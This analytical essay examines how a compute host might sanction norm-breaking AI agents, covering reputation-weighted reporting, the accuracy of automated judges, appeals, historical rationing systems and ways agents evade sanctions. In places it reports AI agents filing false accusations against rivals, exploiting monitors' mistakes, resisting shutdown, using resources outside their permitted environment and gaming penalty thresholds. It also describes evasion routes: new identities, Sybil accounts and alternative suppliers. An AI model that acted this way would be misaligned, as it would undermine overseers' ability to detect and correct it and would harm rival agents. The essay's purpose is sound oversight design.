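5. Weight with escalating penalties. This works like the fourth mechanism, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

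Under the fourth mechanism, an agent's reputation is

ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker accepted and f the number it rejected. With α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the target. When the total reaches 2/3, the platform runs the check, updates the reputation of everyone who contributed, and resets the total. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check.

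After two valid reports and two false ones, an agent's reputation is (2 + 2)/(2 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57, so its next report alone no longer triggers a check. But an agent can keep its reputation at 2/3 indefinitely by filing two valid reports for every false one.

The escalating rule is meant to prevent this. The first false report adds k to the denominator, the second adds 2k, the third 3k, and so on. With k = 3, two false reports add 3 + 6 = 9. The same record of two valid and two false reports now gives a weight of (2 + 2)/(2 + 1 + 2 + 9) = 4/14, or about 0.29, and it would take three reports at that weight to trigger a check.

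| Reports so far | Reputation, ordinary rule | Reputation, escalating rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 valid | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 false | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 2 valid, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 18 valid, 2 false | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 90 valid, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.36 |

An agent that files 300 reports and wants to stay at 2/3 or above can make 100 of them false under the ordinary rule, but only 9 under the escalating one. The last two rows show that the escalating rule also penalizes honest agents for occasional mistakes. An honest agent that is right nine times out of ten is back at its starting reputation after 20 reports, and well below it after 100. Runs of 15 rounds were probably too short for this to matter much, but on a platform that lasts for months, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence. The host could address this by letting old mistakes expire.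 Johnson's protocol for a shared knowledge base already gives less weight to old evidence about an agent.

Both rules also count every report equally. The retailer's agent could file accurate reports about trivial offences for weeks, then use its good reputation for one false report against the haulier on the busiest day of the year.

### No mechanism won everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how much faster it removed agents that had broken a norm than agents that had not. Random removal scores 1. A mechanism scores 3 if the share of violators it removes is always three times the share of compliant agents it removes. The best score in each row is in bold.

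| Competition | Bad agents | Remove on report | Check first | Remove false reporters | Reputation | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Prompted to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint about reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
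| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Prompted to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint about reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Prompted to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
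| Fishery | Given a hint about reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best in five of the six settings where the prompt mentioned misusing reports, because the bad agents filed so many false reports that the mechanism soon removed them. But it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. It also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects.

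The escalating rule never removes an agent for reporting. It only reduces the agent's influence, and removal has to wait until others report that agent. This is sometimes slower, but the rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safer choice for a host that does not know what kind of bad agents to expect.

Small differences in the table mean little. The escalating rule with k = 3 scored 2.76 against fine-tuned marketers when averaged over eight repetitions, but 3.40 when the researchers tested different values of k and averaged over only four. The score also does not measure how many violators a mechanism removed. A mechanism that removed only a few agents, nearly all of them guilty, would score very well but leave most violators in place.

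The reputation rules probably worked by weakening the reports of agents that had made false accusations, rather than by deterring those accusations. Agents read in their prompts that a report could get its target banned, but not that a false report could count against the reporter. They could see who had been removed, but not whose reports had failed, so a dishonest agent could not tell that its reputation had fallen. It could go on accusing rivals, with less and less effect. Showing agents their reputations might deter some false reports, but it would also let a dishonest agent see when its reputation was high enough to risk another.

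Reporting was voluntary, so many violations may have gone unreported. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues propose paying agents to monitor one another. The money would come from the fees agents pay to use a service rather than from fines, because an offender might leave and return under another identity before paying a fine. Payments would be in a currency internal to the system. A host could use compute credits as that currency, but agents would then earn compute for any report that convinced the checker, including false ones.

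### How accurate automated judges are

Four of the five mechanisms depend on a checker. The scores depend on a second judge, GPT-5-mini, which decided afterwards who had actually broken a norm. Ye and Steinhardt compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, which applied more detailed rules to full transcripts. If GPT-5.4 was right, GPT-5-mini made the following errors.

| Competition | Violators it missed | Compliant agents it flagged |
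|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 24% | 3% |
| Chatbots | 20% | 18% |
| Fishery | 24% | 6% |

The checker used during the runs, Qwen3-0.6B, was far smaller than GPT-5-mini and, unlike it, could not see the agents' private reasoning. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them misconduct. The best model missed fewer than 10% of the misconduct cases and the worst missed about 70%. Qwen3-0.6B ranked poorly at spotting misconduct, though it raised relatively few false alarms. Such a checker rejects many accurate reports, which is especially harmful when the host punishes agents for rejected reports.

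Models that missed less misconduct generally accused more innocent agents. False alarms harm those agents and also weaken deterrence. Requiring monitors to quote evidence did not solve this problem. For open breaches of safety rules, the requirement reduced missed cases but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret text that is easy to quote.

Specialised training helped only with the kind of misconduct in the training data. A small model trained to spot insecure code went from missing 59% of such cases to none, but it then missed 86% of cases where a coding model had exploited a loophole in its task. A host that trained a monitor on last year's violations could make it worse at catching new kinds.

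An accuser can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break its company's rules. They rewarded the model whenever their automated judges found a violation. An ordinary program could check most of the 20 rules, but a language model judged four of them. Human reviewers agreed with only 39.6% of a sample of 208 of its verdicts. One of the four rules required the agent to get confirmation before changing a booking. During one training run, the number of breaches of this rule that the judge found rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the records confirmed none of them. Agents that earned credits for successful reports could also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes in this way.

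Judges do much better when they see the right evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the identical replies in the faultless versions just as often, so it was guessing. When told to check each step, the same model caught every such fault and flagged none of 100 faultless runs. Faults that researchers insert are probably easier to recognise than a misleading message to a competitor.

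Monitors in *AutoRAS* (2026) agreed with human reviewers on 95% to 97% of 900 yes-or-no questions about nine types of failure. If most of the correct answers were no, a monitor that never found a failure would also have scored well, so these results may not be as much better than those in *PROBE* as they look. The tasks were exam questions, where mistakes are easier to identify than in negotiations.

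Some checks don't require a large model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that falsely reported finishing a task. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human review. The warehouse host could use such a classifier to choose which messages to examine, then compare their claims with its log. For hoarding, the log alone may be enough, much as signed records were enough to prove every accurate report in the simulated town.

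### If the penalty were a temporary cut, with an appeal

Ye and Steinhardt suggest that slowing agents down or temporarily suspending them, instead of removing them, might reduce the harm from mistakes but would also weaken the incentive to comply. In the marketing example, an innocent agent that the platform removes after round 3 loses 4 votes in each of the 12 remaining rounds, or 48 votes, and its 15 rivals gain 3.2 votes each. If the platform instead halves the agent's compute for two rounds, and this halves its votes, the agent loses 4 votes and each rival gains less than 0.3. The harm to an innocent agent and its rivals' reward for lying both fall to a twelfth, but the penalty for an agent that really broke the norm falls just as much.

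A determined rival could make up for the smaller penalty by repeating the accusation. If it got the host to impose six such cuts in a row, the innocent agent would lose 24 votes, half of what it would lose if removed. Graduated penalties could make the result worse, because each wrongly accepted report would count as another offence. The host therefore still needs to track how reliable reporters are. It could also be more sceptical when agents report their direct competitors, as Ye and Steinhardt suggest, though competitors may be best placed to notice a violation.

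An appeal would let the host use a checker that needs little compute for most reports and save a better judge for disputed cases. If the first checker wrongly upholds 18 of 100 false reports, the better judge reviews 18 appeals from innocent agents. If it also gets 18% of those wrong, about 3 agents stay punished. This assumes the two make unrelated mistakes. Johnson warns that agents running on the same model tend to make the same errors, so the appeal should go to a different model or to a person.

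A person may be too slow to decide an appeal against a compute cut. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations whose agents deal with one another name arbitrators and agree on standards of evidence, but notes that this works only at human speed. A one-day cut could be over before anyone had read the appeal. The host could wait for the decision before imposing the cut, unless the violation was doing continuing harm. If it imposed the cut first and the appeal succeeded, it could restore the lost tokens but not the sales the agent had missed.

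The accused agent may also fail to defend itself. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 14 models complete a task correctly or take over correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could see evidence supporting the work but could not disprove the accusation. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in 3.5% of runs and Qwen-3.5-9B in 68.7%. The accusations concerned faulty work rather than broken norms, but the results are a good reason not to treat an agent's confession as proof. A rule requiring checkable evidence before the agent undid its work made false confessions less than half as severe in two of the models.

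The retailer should therefore be able to appeal on its agent's behalf. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found almost no way to challenge an action in the agent systems it reviewed, and points out that people cannot contest an action they cannot identify. The warehouse host would need to send the retailer a case number, the norm the agent is accused of breaking and the relevant log entries. It should also set aside tokens for the appeal, so that the agent can still explain what it did after its compute is cut.

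## Computing systems that already ration rule-breakers

At the University of Utah, a program called Arbiter temporarily lowers a researcher's quota when they use too much of a shared computer, and emails them a graph of what they were running. Arbiter is probably the closest existing system to a compute cut that grows with repeated offences, although it penalizes people rather than AI agents.

### Arbiter on university clusters

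Arbiter runs on login nodes, the machines through which researchers reach a large computing cluster. Many people share each node, so the university asks them to do only light work there, such as editing files, and to send heavy calculations to a queue for other machines. Some new users do not know the rule, and others break it to avoid the queue.

Gardner, Migacz and Haymore (2019), in *Arbiter*, describe how the program gives each user a "badness score" from 0 to 100. At every check, the score for a resource such as processor time changes by

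- ηu/Q if u ≥ C
- −μ(1 − u/C) if u < C

where u is the user's current use, Q the most they can use, and C the threshold for excessive use. The constants η and μ set the fastest rise and the fastest fall. Because μ is smaller than η, the score falls more slowly than it rises. A short burst of heavy use goes unpunished, but repeated bursts add up.

The University of Utah's Center for High Performance Computing (CHPC) publishes the current settings in its *General HPC Cluster Policies*. On most login nodes, the threshold is about 1 processor core or 4 GB of memory. A user running at 1 core reaches the first penalty in about 15 minutes, and one running at 2 cores reaches it in about 7.5 minutes.

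| Status | Share of normal quota | Cores | Memory | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 4 | 8 GB | – |
| Penalty 1 | 80% | 3.2 | 6.4 GB | 30 minutes |
| Penalty 2 | 50% | 2 | 4 GB | 60 minutes |
| Penalty 3 | 30% | 1.2 | 2.4 GB | 120 minutes |

After each penalty the user gets the full quota back. Another offence brings the next penalty, up to the third, which repeats for any further offences. If the user stops offending, Arbiter lowers the recorded penalty by one level every three hours, so even the worst record is clear after nine hours.

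Even with these penalties, a user can get more compute by overusing the machine than by complying. At the third level, a user who ignores the emails and takes every available core all day alternates between about 4 minutes with 4 cores and 2 hours with 1.2, an average of about 1.3 cores. That is a third of what they would have had without Arbiter, but still more than the 1 core at which the score starts to rise. The better reason to comply is that the queue gives access to far more powerful machines.

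Arbiter issued an average of 10.7 penalties a day soon after its launch. Staff received fewer alerts about heavy overall use once enforcement began, though Gardner and colleagues considered the tool too new for a reliable estimate of its effect. A lower quota reduces the load even if users don't change their behaviour, so the drop could have come from incapacitation alone. Arbiter also began emailing users at the same time as it began cutting their quotas, and some may have stopped only because they learned the rule. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to know how often users offended again after their quota was restored, and how often they did so after receiving an email but no quota cut.

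Other research centres have adopted Arbiter. The cancer research centre Fred Hutch used to run a program that could kill all of a user's processes when it detected heavy use. According to Fred Hutch's *Resource management for interactive login nodes*, the centre found this "a bit draconian" and switched to Arbiter, which slows the processes down so that users can end them properly. The centre's penalties are mild, cutting a quota of 16 cores to about 12 and then to about 9. Its sample email wrongly tells the user that their memory limit is now 755% of the original, when it has not changed.

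Arbiter could also penalise innocent users, even though it only measured consumption. *Open-Source Contributions to Arbiter2* (Gardner, 2020) reports a bug that counted memory against users when the operating system had taken it to cache files. In *head node abuse* (Michael, 2021), an administrator at another site reported "considerable success" with Arbiter after about a year, but had also needed to change how it handled cached memory.

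Another contributor to the *head node abuse* discussion (2021) expected the few people who misuse a node on purpose to find ways round the limits. One way was to move to another node, because penalties at first applied only on the node where the offence happened. The University of Utah CHPC's *Changes in Arbiter Implementation* (2021) describes closing this gap by extending each penalty to every node in the same group.

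### BitTorrent and its free riders

BitTorrent is a system for sharing large files in which each user's client program downloads blocks of a file from other users and uploads blocks it already has. Uploading takes bandwidth, so a selfish user would prefer only to download, and there is no host to measure use or impose penalties.

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues explain in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* how clients discourage free-riding. A client sends data mainly to the peers that have recently sent it data fastest. Every ten seconds it reviews the list and stops serving peers that have become too slow, which is called choking. The client measures each peer's speed itself, so nobody has to report an offence or judge a report. Choking a free-rider also frees bandwidth for a better partner, so the client benefits from punishing and has no reason to leave it to others, which would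 be second-order free-riding.

If clients applied this rule strictly, newcomers could never start, because they have no blocks to offer. Each client therefore also serves a few randomly chosen peers, two at a time by default in the original software. This gives newcomers their first blocks and helps the client find faster partners.

A free rider can download using these gifts alone. Suppose every client has 50 neighbours and serves two of them at random. A free rider with 50 neighbours receives data from two of them at any moment, on average. If it connects to 500 clients instead, it receives data from about 20.

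Locher, Moore and colleagues, in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, built a client called BitThief that never uploads any real data. It still downloaded entire files, often quickly, and did not need seeders, the users who already have the whole file and share it. In experiments on the research network PlanetLab, Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues found that selfish clients could seriously slow down everybody else's downloads.

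BitTyrant, a client built by Piatek and colleagues, exploits the rule more subtly. The researchers measured about 300,000 BitTorrent addresses in April 2006 and used the results to model how clients trade. In the model, a client that sent a peer more than about 14 kilobytes a second was almost certain to get data back, so sending more gained it little. BitTyrant sends each peer only as much as it needs to and picks the peers that give the most in return. With BitTyrant, a client that could upload 1 megabit a second downloaded 70% faster in the median case.

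Each user gained from running BitTyrant whether or not others ran it. But if everyone ran it, average performance could fall, because BitTorrent relied on fast users sending more than they had to. BitTorrent worked well for years with a penalty that was easy to avoid, probably because most people ran ordinary clients and never tried to avoid it.

The rule also treats honest users with slow connections much like free riders. In the same model, clients with little upload capacity almost never earned data in return, even when they uploaded all they could. They still received more than they sent because of the random gifts. A host that cuts compute whenever an agent contributes too little would need to provide a similar minimum of compute to agents that can't contribute more.

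### Routers and traffic that will not slow down

Internet routers have a problem closer to the warehouse's, since many senders use the same link and some may take more than their share. Most senders use TCP, a set of rules that makes a program slow down when the network starts losing its data. A program that ignores the losses takes capacity from those that slow down. Suppose five senders share a link that carries 10 megabits a second. If one keeps sending 8, the other four slow down to 0.5 each, although an equal share would be 2.

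Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, argued that routers should identify such traffic and restrict its bandwidth while the link is congested. Otherwise nothing would stop developers from writing programs that never slow down. In the worst case, the network could suffer congestion collapse, staying busy but delivering little useful data. In the example, a router could limit the offender to 1 megabit, leaving 2.25 for each of the others. The offender would do worse than if it had slowed down with the rest, so its developer would have a reason to follow the rules.

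Offenders were hard to recognise. When packet losses quadruple, an ordinary TCP sender roughly halves its speed, so a sender that carries on as before stands out. But a router can monitor only the traffic passing through it, and a sender held back by a slow connection elsewhere may also show little change. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) still treated ways of handling unresponsive traffic as work in progress. Floyd traced the idea to a 1984 document, which proposed disconnecting computers that ignored requests to slow down and warned that detecting them was "non-trivial".

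Network operators seem to have moved towards an alternative that Floyd and Fall also discussed, isolating each stream of traffic from the others. McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren, in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, observe that operators were increasingly using fair queuing and similar methods. Under fair queuing, a router gives each stream its own queue and serves the queues in turn. The greedy sender in the example gets 2 megabits like everyone else, and the rest of its data waits or gets lost.

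This is a cap, because the sender faces the same limit whether or not it slows down. The router never has to identify rule-breakers, so it cannot mistake another sender for one. A host worried about agents overloading its platform could likewise give every agent a fixed share of compute and reserve sanctions for conduct that a fixed share doesn't prevent.

### Suspensions and quotas at AI companies in 2026

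AI companies also ration their customers' access to the compute that agents run on. The clearest case involves Antigravity, Google's coding tool, whose subscribers get an allowance for using the company's Gemini models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Google had cut off subscribers, including some paying $250 a month, who were using the tool to supply tokens to OpenClaw, a third-party open-source agent.

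Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity at Google DeepMind, wrote that the extra traffic had "tremendously degraded the quality of service" for other users and that Google needed to shut it off quickly. He acknowledged that some of the people affected had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access. Google maintained that it had cut access only to Antigravity, but PiunikaWeb (2026) found users who had also lost Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. One user posted an email showing that Google had disabled their whole account, though the email did not mention OpenClaw.

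Google later reversed the suspensions. A reply on its developer forum, in the thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". Another person in that thread had corrected the offending setting the evening before but still lost access, and a penalty that comes after the user has complied teaches them little.

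Users have continued to complain about the appeals process, though nobody has verified their claims. One wrote in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* that the form offered only a checkbox, with no room to explain. In the thread *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, the original poster reported appealing several times without an answer.

In the thread *Appeal*, a user describes being suspended twice by Google. After the first suspension, the user assumed that OpenClaw was to blame, stopped using it with a Google login, and got access back in three days. But the user had also installed an extension that automatically sent messages to trigger early quota resets. It kept running, and Google suspended the account again. If the story is accurate, the user wanted to comply but failed because they did not know what they had done wrong. An AI agent whose compute is cut without explanation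 could make the same mistake.

A second controversy began on 28 November, when a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account. Many people assumed Antigravity was the cause. Copes (2026), in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, reports that Google restored the account within about a day and called the lock a "false positive" from systems that look for hijacked accounts. Noah had activated a trial on an account he had not used for a while. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and promised to let more people unlock their accounts by text message.

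The suspension shows that fear of a large penalty can drive users away, though it had nothing to do with a norm for agents. Copes quotes one developer who was "terrified" of using a Gemini subscription and another who decided to hold off on Antigravity altogether. Neither had broken a rule, but both worried about losing the email account on which much of their lives depended. In the condition (p − f)L > G, their expected loss is fL. They could avoid it only by leaving, and some did.

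Google responded by reducing the penalty. It said on 30 November that it would normally warn a user first and then disable only the service they had misused. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, under the Antigravity terms of 1 December, a user who commits a violation will lose access only to that tool. The terms also provide for appeals, according to Copes, and allow people to run the unmodified tool from other agents and interfaces. They still forbid sharing accounts or using an Antigravity login to reach the models directly.

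A company can also reduce users' compute by deducting more quota for each token. In late November, a user called mascarenhas reported in *agy acp --agent &lt;custom-agent&gt; consumes 4x Gemini quota per token* that a new version of Antigravity's command-line tool deducted four times as much quota per token for custom agents. An allowance that had covered 2 million tokens would then cover only 500,000, a 75% cut. This was not a sanction, because it did not depend on breaking a rule.

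VentureBeat reports that Anthropic throttled access to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025 after saying that some customers were abusing it by running it around the clock. In early 2026, Anthropic also began checking which program was sending requests, to block third-party tools.

All these measures penalized operators rather than agents. The person who chose to connect OpenClaw to Antigravity lost the subscription, while the agent may have stopped working without any sign that a rule existed. A host that hopes to change an agent's conduct may instead lose the customer, as some operators responded by leaving. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that the agent would drop support for Google, and other users said they would stop using Gemini.

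### Why these systems say little about deterrence

| | Arbiter | BitTorrent | Restricting unresponsive traffic | Antigravity suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system looks for | Heavy processor or memory use | Peers that send little data | Senders that do not slow down | Use through forbidden tools |
| How automatic the penalty is | Fully | Fully | Fully, as proposed | Partly, as far as users could tell |
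| Graduated | Yes, in three steps | No, but reviewed every ten seconds | Not necessarily | Not in February; a warning first under the November policy |
| Appeal | Users can contact staff | None | None | A form |
| Innocent users affected | Some may have been, through the cached-memory bug | Honest users with slow connections | Possible, since detection is difficult | Google admitted that some did not know the rule; others claimed mistakes |

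A graduated compute cut is feasible. Arbiter detects heavy use within minutes, reduces the quota, gives the reason and later restores the quota, all without staff involvement. A host could build a similar system for limiting tokens. The Antigravity case suggests that the explanation and the appeal are harder to get right than the cut.

Violations were easier to detect in these systems than they would be for many norms among agents. No system in the table has to decide, for example, whether a message to a competitor was misleading. Arbiter and BitTorrent measure quantities that pass through them anyway. Google had to work out which tool was sending the requests, and its penalty caused far more dispute.

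In most of these cases, the offence was taking too much of the resource that the penalty withheld. Cutting the supply stops that kind of harm directly, even if the offender learns nothing. Hoarding warehouse slots takes very few tokens, so a compute cut would have to work by deterrence, and these systems provide hardly any evidence that deterrence works. Arbiter comes closest, because its users read about the penalty and can choose what to do next, but its published results do not include how many reoffended.

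An ordinary BitTorrent client or TCP sender follows a fixed program, so only its developers can reason about a penalty. BitTyrant's developers studied the rule and wrote a client that uploaded as little as the rule allowed. A capable AI agent might do the same without a developer's help. If it read Utah's policy page, it could work out how long it could run at full power before its badness score reached 100, and stop just before then.

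## Ways round the sanction: new identities, other suppliers and help from allies

An agent loses no more from a compute cut than the cheapest way round it would cost. In the earlier example, a host halved an agent's 1,000 daily credits for four days, and the agent lost 400 because each credit earned a net 0.2. If the agent can buy the 2,000 missing credits elsewhere for 0.05 more each, it loses only 100. If it can return under a new identity for 80, it loses 80. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss falls from 120 to 30 or 24, which is too little to deter a violation worth 100.

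A longer cut would deter an agent that buys replacement credits, but not one that takes a new identity. Replacement credits cost 25 a day, so a 14-day cut would cost the agent 350, enough to deter it again. A new identity costs 80 however long the cut lasts, so the agent would not be deterred even if detection were certain. Both escapes also restore the agent's compute, so the sanction fails to incapacitate the agent as well as to deter it. Operators that refuse to evade the cut still lose the full 400, so the sanction is harshest on those most willing to accept it.

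### New identities

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; final version 2001) works out how much a community loses when its members can change identity for free. Players in the model meet at random and either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, neither earns anything. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up what an identity has done, but not who is behind it.

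If identities are fixed, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A player who is likely to stay then loses more than it gains by cheating. If new identities are free, a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. Cooperation can still survive if established players often take advantage of newcomers and newcomers put up with it, because a cheat who returns under a new identity must go through this treatment again.

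Distrusting newcomers also penalises honest ones. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better. The average player earns about 5% less than under full cooperation if a tenth of the players leave each round, and 14% less if a quarter leave. Platforms where agents come and go quickly would therefore lose the most by distrusting newcomers.

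A compute host could impose these dues by giving newcomers half the normal allowance for three days. An agent returning under a new identity would then lose 300 in earnings on top of the original 80. Its expected loss would be 114, enough to deter the violation, but every honest newcomer would also lose 300. In the model, dues do least harm when established players receive what newcomers lose, which is a reason to share the withheld tokens among existing agents rather than leave processors idle.

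An operator can also run many identities at once (a Sybil attack). If the host gives each identity free credits, an operator who spends 80 credits on a new one recovers them within a day, even on half the normal allowance. The operator can also keep spare identities that have already served their probation, so cutting one identity's compute has little effect.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed why participants who test one another still can't reliably stop one operator from posing as several. Without an authority to confirm identities, two identities can prove they are separate only by doing something one party couldn't do alone. For example, each might have to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of processing to solve but very little to check. But an operator with 50 times the processing power of the weakest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the tests happen at different times,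 it can reuse the same machines and pass as any number. Letting members vouch for newcomers has a similar flaw. If five members are enough to admit somebody, an operator with five accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes.

A host can act as the missing authority, but some common checks are cheap to defeat. A University of Cambridge index tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. *How much does an army of bots cost?* (The Star, 2025) gives average prices from $0.08 for Facebook to $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Cambridge researchers found high prices in Japan and Australia, which they attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Stricter checks can evidently make false identities more expensive. However, these prices are for accounts on consumer platforms, and a warehouse could ask its customers for more than a phone number.

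### Why agents are hard to count

Even an honest host may not know how many agents it is dealing with. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, so that a host can sanction the operator. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. A host needs thick identification to punish an agent for something its operator could not reasonably have prevented.

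Thick identification is much harder. An agent may create seventeen copies for one job and shut them down afterwards. Agents built on different companies' models may work as a single team. An agent's weights, instructions and memories may also be gradually replaced until nothing of the original is left. Outsiders have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which can be misleading. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could change 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and relaunch it as a new model. There is no accepted standard for whether the new version should inherit the penalty. People can use biometric checks to prove that they are distinct, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that agents have no bodies to check and that copying their abilities costs almost nothing.

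Arbel and colleagues use twins to explain why a mistake here matters. If Betty breaks a rule and the authorities punish Anna, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. If the twins want the same things and do not mind which of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences, or give Betty her own property before anyone can seize it. Two copies of the retailer's agent would behave like these cooperating twins if both wanted only to get the retailer its slots. The host would then have to cut the compute of both, because either could do the other's work. But if each copy cared only about its own task, cutting both would punish an innocent agent.

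Some models seem to treat their copies as insurance. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said the machine held their only copy. A compute cut that leaves other copies running might therefore matter less to such a model.

The remedy in *How to Count AIs* is a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by people named on a public register. The company would hold the agents' money and compute, and any penalty would fall on the whole company. Its agents would have a reason to keep rule-breakers away from the shared supply, and companies that failed to do so would eventually run out of compute. This legal argument is untested, and the register does not exist yet. The proposal also favours limited liability, under which a company can lose only what it owns, so an operator could set up many companies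 with little compute in each. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs to discourage this, and courts could make owners pay when a company holds too little to cover the harm it does.

### Making a new identity more expensive

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent's identity to a verified legal entity, so that creating a new one takes more than opening an account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends also letting other agents see which identities share an owner, so that ten favourable references from one owner's agents would count for little. But registration reduces operators' privacy and excludes those who can't or won't identify themselves. Friedman and Resnick suggest a compromise in which an intermediary gives each person a single identity for each community, and encryption prevents even the intermediary from knowing which identity belongs to whom.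 The scheme fails if people lend one another their names, and a company could get round a similar rule by setting up subsidiaries.

A deposit makes escape more expensive, because the host keeps the money if it proves a violation. With a deposit of 260, the agent in the example would lose 340 by abandoning its identity. Its expected loss would be 102, just above the gain. Unlike an entry fee, the deposit goes back to an honest agent when it leaves. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for a market of AI agents, takes part of an agent's deposit when a random check finds a fault, and deactivates the agent when too little is left. Deposits share a problem that Friedman and Resnick identified in entry fees, which is that an amount large enough to deter a rich participant may keep out a poor one. A deposit of 260 might be trivial for the retailer but more than the furniture maker can afford.

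A good reputation can work like a deposit if it is hard to build, because an agent that changes identity loses it. Many reputations are easy to fake. *SYLVA* describes rings of accounts that hire one another and post five-star ratings. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tested ratings that depend on whether payments connect a seller to businesses the buyer already trusts. They used records of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, and simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that relies on similarities between customers. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a network of trust to limit how much clients can lose to sellers with false identities.

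If each operator had a single allowance, like the household shares in the Japanese villages, the host would not have to decide whether two copies are the same agent. But one badly behaved agent could then delay the deliveries of all the operator's other agents.

### Other suppliers

A provider can cut off only the agents that use its models or machines. The table shows how far that reaches.

| What the agent runs on | Who can cut its compute | How the operator can replace it |
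|---|---|---|
| Credits that only the host issues | The host | Open another account or borrow from another agent |
| A developer's closed model | The developer, or the cloud firm that resells access | Use a reseller or a rival model |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | The cloud firm, if it can tell which machines the agent uses | Copy the model to another cloud firm's machines |
| An open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Only the operator | No replacement needed |

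An operator could avoid compute cuts by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This may mean accepting a weaker model and spending a lot upfront, so few operators would do it to escape a single cut. Suppose suitable machines cost 2,000 more than buying the same compute from a provider, and each cut costs the operator 400. An operator that expects one cut would not buy the machines, but one that expects six would save 400 by buying them. Harsher penalties for repeat offences could therefore push the most frequent offenders onto machines the provider doesn't control.

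There is good evidence that determined customers can get round a provider's restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies went through resellers, who spread the requests across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

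These companies had staff and money and were collecting material to train their own models, so the case doesn't show what an agent would do by itself. In tests during 2026, AI agents sometimes used resources outside their permitted environment. A host therefore can't assume that an agent will accept a cut in compute just because its operator hasn't arranged another supply.

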